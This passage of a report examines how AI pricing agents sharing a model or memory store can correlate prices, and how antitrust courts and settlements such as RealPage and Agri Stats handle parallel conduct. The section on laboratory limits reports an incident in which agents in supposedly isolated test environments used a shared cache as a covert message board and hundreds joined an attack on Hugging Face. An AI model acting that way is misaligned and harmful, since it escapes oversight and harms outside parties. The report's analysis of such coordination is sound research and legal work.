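This shows that false information caused the errors, since the model stayed the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of sharing that information, because every trader read the same comments in both versions. To isolate it, the experimenter could give each trader different comments, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic, and check whether the errors cancel out. The traders also started with the same cash and shares, so they tended to reach their limits at the same time. An experimenter can easily create a shared input like this by accident.

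### Rewards for matching and for differing

The bidding and trading experiments didn't reward agents for acting alike. Ballestero and colleagues varied the reward, and their results for pairs of different models help separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of the incentive. The figures are the percentage of pairs that gave the same answer:

| Who answered | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
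|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Rewarding a match raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. Copies matched most often, but mainly because they already agreed without a reward.

Individual models differed widely. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave matching answers 92% of the time without a reward, 92% when matching was rewarded and 93% when differing was rewarded. Because the reward made no difference, this agreement was purely a common reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of matching rose from 61% without a reward to 85% when matching was rewarded, and fell to 12% when differing was rewarded. On average, telling models that they were facing an identical copy or a person had little effect.

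*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also had copies of a model play without communicating, and told them their counterpart was the same model. In most two-player games, the copies scored above the Nash baseline, the result standard game theory predicts for players who each choose their best strategy. Some models fell below it when their copies needed to choose different actions, and coordination was much less reliable in teams.

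A shared model can also affect what a message means. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off. The other player sees only the light and has to guess the animal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead give up 5 to reveal the animal, which guarantees 5 overall. Players who haven't agreed what the light means should take the guaranteed 5, because the second player would otherwise be as likely to guess wrong as right.

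Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well with a copy of itself. In one game, its partner, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, took the light to mean "dog", and they lost. A link therefore helped only when both players gave the signal the same meaning, and being copies didn't guarantee this. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical copy, it revealed the animal in only about 5% of games, down from 75%. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

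### Competing for limited capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. With four agents and capacity for two, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in about 31%.

The researchers blame similar reasoning, which can cause overload in two ways. Agents may all make requests in the same rounds, or each may make requests too often regardless of what the others do. For some groups, the evidence fits the second explanation better. When the prompts told all three agents in a group to be optimistic, they overloaded the resource, which had room for one agent, in 89% of rounds. Yet the reported diversity measure was 2.98 out of a possible 3, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06 between two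 agents' requests. Three independent agents would cause an overload in about 90% of rounds if each made a request in 80% of them.

The shared prompt seems to have made every agent too eager to request, a common reaction that a test for correlation would miss. When the prompts told all three agents to be cautious, overloads fell to 25%. Making the optimistic agents' choices more independent would not have helped much unless they also requested less often. The comparison between larger and smaller models is less informative because the runs also differed in their prompts and in how the researchers added randomness.

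### A store that nobody had called shared

The clearest experiment on the link is in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Two agents each received half of a calculation. One had to add the digits of 861298 (34), and the other those of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Each had access to a store for its own intermediate results, and no prompt mentioned another agent.

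With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. The researchers then replaced the shared store with a private one for each agent, keeping the model and prompts the same, and successes fell to zero in both versions. The successes must therefore have depended on the shared store.

The agents interacted, but there is little sign that they meant to. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their half of the calculation in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, which looks like ordinary note-taking. In the main experiment, 381 of the agents with half a calculation read an entry written by another agent. Only 21 of them mentioned another person, agent or process in their recorded reasoning, and none of those 21 ran on GPT-6 Astra. But the written reasoning may not include everything that influenced an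 agent.

The prompt's routine instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" also mattered. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in only 1 of 50 runs, because they looked at the store only once, while it was still empty. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in the original 100 runs because its agents never saved their half of the calculation. When the researchers put the missing value in the store for them, the agents used it in every run.

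Pricing agents could become linked in the same way if a vendor let them save demand estimates in one place. An investigator would find no messages between the agents, but a log of which agents wrote and read each entry would reveal the link. The experiment made such links easier to form than they might be elsewhere, because the tasks named the value each agent was missing and all agents in a run used the same model.

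### From the laboratory to a live market

An experiment can show that a shared model can make bids move together, but not that it caused the correlation in a particular market, where bidders may also share suppliers or watch each other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work, since the Ethereum bidders they studied don't run language models.

The size of an effect is even harder to carry over. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.6 made the correlation between bidding agents undetectable. In the shared-memory study, agents running on GPT-5.4 mini read each other's entries in 33 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 6 of 29 valid runs in a second. Part of the gap arose because the model often put several commands in one reply in the second version, which the software rejected. Two firms using the same model might therefore behave quite differently because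 of technical details neither has considered.

Simulated markets also leave out much of what makes real ones stable or unstable. Ross and colleagues built a market with one share and set its true value themselves. Real traders would have had to estimate that value, and some would probably have bet against a crowd following false commentary.

Laboratory experiments can also understate the risk, because real systems may contain links that nobody planned. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* describes a July 2026 incident in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared software cache as a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it, roughly 700 of which took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

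A vendor could partly fill this gap by randomly choosing which of its clients receive a new version of its pricing model first. An analyst could then compare pairs of clients in cities too far apart to compete, so that neither would be responding to the other's prices. If prices moved together more closely in pairs using the same version than in pairs using different versions during the same weeks, the shared model would be the likely cause. The test would measure that effect in a real market, but it would need the vendor's cooperation and enough clients to detect a correlation that may be very small.

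## Documents and testimony: what courts require beyond parallel conduct

A court deciding why prices rose several years ago relies on price records, firms' documents, and witnesses, because it can't rerun the market with a different model. It also answers a narrower question than economists do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so high prices violate it only if firms agreed on them.

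Courts call it conscious parallelism when firms knowingly match one another's prices. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) traces the rule that this doesn't prove an agreement to four Supreme Court decisions between 1939 and 1954. Those decisions also allow courts to infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, without a contract or an explicit exchange of promises. In 1984 the Court said a plaintiff must show "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Kovacic and colleagues object that this phrase could also describe rivals who repeatedly follow one another's price rises without ever talking.

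### Matsushita and Twombly

In *Matsushita* (1986), Japanese electronics makers faced a claim that they had conspired to sell below cost in the United States, drive out American firms and then raise prices. The Supreme Court held that conduct equally consistent with competition and conspiracy does not, by itself, support an inference of conspiracy. To reach trial, a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. Price data that fit both explanations equally well are therefore not enough, however extensive. The Court feared that mistaken verdicts would deter firms from cutting prices. Kovacic and colleagues point out that this concern has less force when firms are accused of raising prices.

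*Twombly* (2007) extended the plausibility requirement to the complaint that opens a lawsuit. The plaintiffs alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The Court held that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy were not enough. It wanted to keep weak claims from forcing companies into expensive document disclosure, or into settling to avoid it. But private plaintiffs now need some sign of an agreement before they can demand the documents most likely to prove one.

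### Should tacit collusion be illegal?

In 1962 the antitrust scholar Donald Turner argued that a few large sellers can keep prices high without any agreement, because each can see that its rivals would match a price cut. Bunda's *Monsanto, Matsushita, and "Conscious Parallelism"* (2006) recounts Turner's contrasting example of 200 producers who all hold their price after a fall in demand leaves them working at 60% of capacity. Any of them could cut its price slightly and win many more sales without its rivals noticing. Turner thought their failure to cut prices would be almost conclusive evidence of an agreement.

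Turner also asked what a court could order a handful of sellers to stop doing. An order to ignore their rivals' likely reactions would require them to make bad business decisions. He later proposed legislation to break up concentrated industries, but Congress never passed it.

Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a federal judge, argued against Turner in 1969 that sellers find it harder to sustain high prices without communicating than Turner assumed, and that courts should treat tacit collusion as a violation. According to *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep* (Panner, 2018), Posner held this view for decades but abandoned it after Louis Kaplow defended a similar position in a 2013 book. Posner had come to agree with Turner that courts have no effective remedy.

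The dispute affects what the tests of pricing programs can prove in court. Suppose an investigator forces one program to cut its price and the other punishes the cut. This would be evidence of the offence itself on Posner's earlier view, but on Turner's view, which the courts have largely adopted, the punishment would be lawful unless someone had agreed to it.

### Wood Pulp

European law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so an authority doesn't have to prove anything like a contract, but it must prove that firms knowingly cooperated. In 1984 the European Commission fined wood pulp producers, partly because they had announced similar prices at about the same time each quarter. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation.

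The Court relied on economic experts who found an explanation other than coordination for the pulp producers' similar price announcements. Paper makers wanted to know pulp prices in advance because pulp was a large part of their costs. News of each announcement spread quickly through buyers, the trade press and agents who worked for several producers. The market's transparency could explain the similar dates, and the interdependence of its main sellers could explain the similar prices. The Court annulled the Commission's finding that the producers had coordinated the announced prices.

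This standard is very hard to meet when an authority has only price data, because data that look collusive often have a plausible innocent explanation. Documents or testimony can spare the authority from having to rule out every such explanation.

### What a plus factor adds

American courts look for plus factors, meaning facts beyond the parallel conduct that make it more likely that the firms had an agreement. Examples include regular opportunities for rivals to communicate, unusually high profits, and actions that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same.

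The invented petrol market shows both the value and the limits of that last factor. When both stations have a cost of 1 and charge 4, each earns 18 a day. A station that raised its price to 5.50 alone would earn only 13.50. But if costs had risen to 3.25, the station would raise its price to about 5.13 even if its rival stayed at 4. Proof that costs had not changed would therefore count against a common reaction. It wouldn't prove an agreement, because the station may have raised its price in the hope that its rival would follow, which the law allows. Bunda notes that a federal appeals court recognised this problem in 2004, saying that evidence of motive and of action against self-interest often only restates the firms' interdependence.

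Some parallel price rises don't depend on what rivals do. In a case that Posner decided in 2015, four wireless carriers had raised the price of individual text messages. Panner, who represented Verizon in the case, argues that each rise made sense by itself because it encouraged customers to buy monthly bundles, and those who kept paying per message cared less about the price. For most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that this drew customers away from Sprint.

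Courts rarely explain how much weight each plus factor deserves. Kovacic and colleagues propose ranking them by strength, S, which is the probability of seeing the factor if there is an agreement divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. If O is the odds against an agreement before the court considers the factor, then:

probability of an agreement = 1/(1 + O/S)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 markets contain an agreement. Parallel pricing occurs in 95% of those markets and in 80% of the others, so its strength is only about 1.2. Investigators find a secret exchange of future prices in 40% of markets with an agreement and 1% of those without, which gives a strength of 40. If the exchange is equally common whether or not prices are parallel, the numbers are:

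| Evidence | Markets with an agreement | Markets without | Probability of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Parallel pricing | 95 | 720 | 12% |
| Parallel pricing and a secret exchange | 38 | about 7 | 84% |

The result depends heavily on how common agreements are to begin with. If only 20 of the 1,000 markets contained an agreement, the same two pieces of evidence would raise the probability to just 49%.

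Kovacic and colleagues call the strongest evidence super plus factors. If the odds of collusion start out even, one factor with a strength of 10 raises the probability of collusion above 90%, the level they assume for a criminal conviction. Two factors with a strength of 4 would also be enough, but only if they are independent. If the second always accompanies the first, as when two emails report the same conversation, the probability stays at 80%.

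Estimating these strengths is difficult. One of their examples is a company that starts rewarding its sales staff for high prices instead of high volume. They suppose that 15% of cartel members and only 0.1% of competing firms do this, so observing it raises the probability of a cartel from 25% to 98%. If 2% of competing firms did it, the probability would rise only to 71%. Records of past cartels can't supply the figure for competing firms, because they cover only cartels, and only those that authorities caught. The strength of a factor also varies by industry. Stable shares of production are weak evidence of a cartel among makers of linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, because their machines run at one speed around the clock. Stable shares would be stronger evidence among vitamin makers, whose output varies more.

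### When rivals share only a vendor

In the example, the secret exchange is strong evidence because competing firms seldom tell one another their future prices. But if a vendor of shared software requires confidential figures from every client, clients will supply them whether or not they have an agreement with one another. Among firms that already use the vendor, supplying the figures therefore has a strength of 1, and the probability of an agreement between them stays at 12%.

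Lawyers sometimes describe such cases as hub-and-spoke conspiracies, with the vendor as the hub and its clients as the spokes. The clients' contracts with the vendor are easy to prove, but it is harder to prove that the clients also had an understanding with one another.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not broken the law by separately licensing the same pricing software. The licences didn't restrict how any hotel set its own prices. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* reports that the court would have been more concerned if the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, or if the software had pooled their confidential data.

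Lower courts have reached different conclusions on similar facts. In 2023 a Tennessee court let renters' claims against RealPage proceed, but only under the rule of reason, which requires proof that the conduct harmed competition. In 2024 a Washington court accepted that plaintiffs suing another vendor, Yardi, had alleged a kind of price fixing that is illegal whatever its effects. In a 2026 ruling on the hotel software company Amadeus, the court focused on the plaintiffs' failure to allege an agreement between competitors.

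### RealPage

In its case against RealPage, the US Justice Department alleged that each landlord had agreed with the company to share confidential data and to use software that aligned rivals' pricing (*Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). The case did not depend on landlords having contracted with one another. The department also alleged that the parties knew the software's purpose, citing their use of a phrase about a rising tide lifting all ships, and that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage hosted. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of the effect on rents is relevant to the harm, but not to what anyone agreed to.

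The Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage on November 24, 2025. It sets separate rules for calculating a recommended rent and for training the models behind the calculation. When calculating a rent, RealPage may not use non-public data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions. One exception applies to a property with too little history, for which RealPage may use data from a different owner's property in another metropolitan area. But it may not use the same data for two competing owners in the same area, which limits one kind of shared signal.

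Other terms concern the software's rent recommendations. The department had alleged that the software never recommended a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but could go above the corresponding ceiling. RealPage must now allow recommended rents to cross either limit by the same percentage, which each landlord sets. RealPage also can't reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or stop them from overriding it.

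The settlement greatly restricts how one landlord's current figures can affect another's rent, but competing landlords can still use the same program. In *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the department how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The question is fair because a program that overestimates how many tenants will stay after a rent rise could still push up every client's rent without using any rival's current data. The department can at least inspect the code and RealPage's records of how the software sets prices, which would help it find such an error.

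A federal judge approved the DOJ's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* notes that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The company has since argued that the deal leaves the states suing it with nothing to pursue, but the states disagree (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October, another judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Because these cases settled, no court has decided after a trial whether the landlords agreed to raise rents.

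### Agri Stats

Agri Stats collected prices, costs and production figures from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors, checked them, and sold the processors detailed reports. It refused to sell the reports to grocery stores, farmers or workers. The government's complaint, published in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), quotes an executive at the pork processor Smithfield who summed up Agri Stats' advice as "Just raise your price." Other executives testified that they couldn't recall using the reports to lower prices and win customers.

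The government also had statistical evidence. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Agri Stats, the department's expert, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports showed to be low as to cut one they showed to be high. Under competition, the two should be about equally likely, other things being equal. But if costs were rising, increases would outnumber cuts anyway, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounts for costs.

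Rysman also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after Agri Stats suspended its reports on those meats because of private lawsuits. The lawsuits could also have made processors more cautious in other ways. Bacon prices are stronger evidence because they rose by over 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped. A steady trend in costs would not produce both changes.

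In April 2026 the court refused to decide the case in Agri Stats' favour without a trial, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*. The parties proposed a settlement on May 7, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start. Its main terms differ from RealPage's:

| | RealPage | Agri Stats |
|---|---|---|
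| Current prices | no use of competitors' non-public data to calculate rents, with narrow exceptions | no sales reports or sharing of non-public prices among processors |
| Minimum age of other data | 12 months, and not from active leases | 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions |
| Level of detail | existing models no narrower than a state, new ones national | mostly industry averages, not figures for one company or plant |
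| Advice | landlords can reject recommendations and set their own limits | no consulting based on pricing information |
| Length | seven years, or as few as four | ten years, or as few as seven |

Agri Stats must also sell most of its remaining reports to anyone who wants them, so that a grocery chain can see the same reports as a processor. This reduces the processors' advantage in negotiations but doesn't stop them from monitoring one another. A critic named Hepner told Agri-Pulse that processors could get around the limits by publishing more of their data (*Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*).

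The two settlements partly answer Turner's question about what a court could order firms to stop doing. A court can restrict a vendor's data and require changes to its software, even though it can't sensibly tell landlords to ignore one another. Bunda proposed in 2006 that the government seek orders against practices that make collusion easier, without the triple damages that private plaintiffs can win. Kovacic and colleagues similarly suggest that courts could accept weaker proof when a public agency asks only for changes in future conduct, since a mistake would do less harm.

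### State laws on common pricing algorithms

State legislatures have tried to regulate shared pricing software more directly. Morgan (2026), in *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing*, counts 51 bills on algorithmic pricing in 24 states in early 2025, up from 10 in all of 2024. Many of the resulting laws instead address prices that a seller tailors to a customer's personal data. By late 2026, California, New York and Connecticut had laws aimed at software that uses competitors' data.

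California's AB 325 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers every industry. It requires proof of a conspiracy or of coercion, which it doesn't define, so it doesn't ban shared pricing software outright. A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that the law applies to public as well as private competitor data. The law also lets complaints under California's antitrust act omit facts that tend to exclude independent action. Most of the state's courts already allowed this, so the provision may change little.

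New York and Connecticut go further, but only for rented homes. The New York provision does not require proof of contact between landlords, though a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in September 2026. The National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes Connecticut's law as a ban on certain rent-setting software, and Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* says it still allows software to use public data. Connecticut therefore appears to prohibit a type of tool without requiring proof that landlords coordinated.

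Such bans are easier to enforce because a regulator only has to show what data the software uses and who follows it. But they also apply to landlords who use the software only to respond faster to falling demand, as many seem to have done in 2009. A ban on pooling competitors' data would also not cover separate pricing agents that share only a model.

### What documents can show

A single line in a document can settle whether firms agreed, even when years of price data can't. Few cartels sign a written agreement, as the road builders of Ticino did, but an email that promises not to undercut a rival rules out most innocent explanations. Documents can also show what a vendor designed its software to do, which price and sales data don't.

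Such evidence can still mislead. In 2009 the chief executive of the chicken company Sanderson Farms told investors that, judging by Agri Stats data, no competitor was going to increase production. His remark shows that he used private information about rivals to plan his own output, but not that any of them had promised him anything. The Smithfield executive's summary likewise records how a customer understood Agri Stats' advice, not what the processors had agreed. Both quotations come from a complaint, and the lawyers who wrote it naturally chose the most damaging lines.

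Testimony often comes from insiders, because authorities offer amnesty to some cartel members who confess. Kovacic and colleagues expect amnesty and heavier penalties together to push firms towards subtler methods that leave less direct evidence. Pricing programs that learn to punish undercutting leave even less, since there may be no one who knows enough to confess. A manager's emails might show only that she bought the software to increase profits, which an honest competitor would also want to do.

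If the only connection between two firms' agents is that they run on the same model, an investigator could read all of both firms' messages and find no link. The most useful document might be an invoice showing that both firms bought the model, but that would be evidence of a shared input, not of an agreement.
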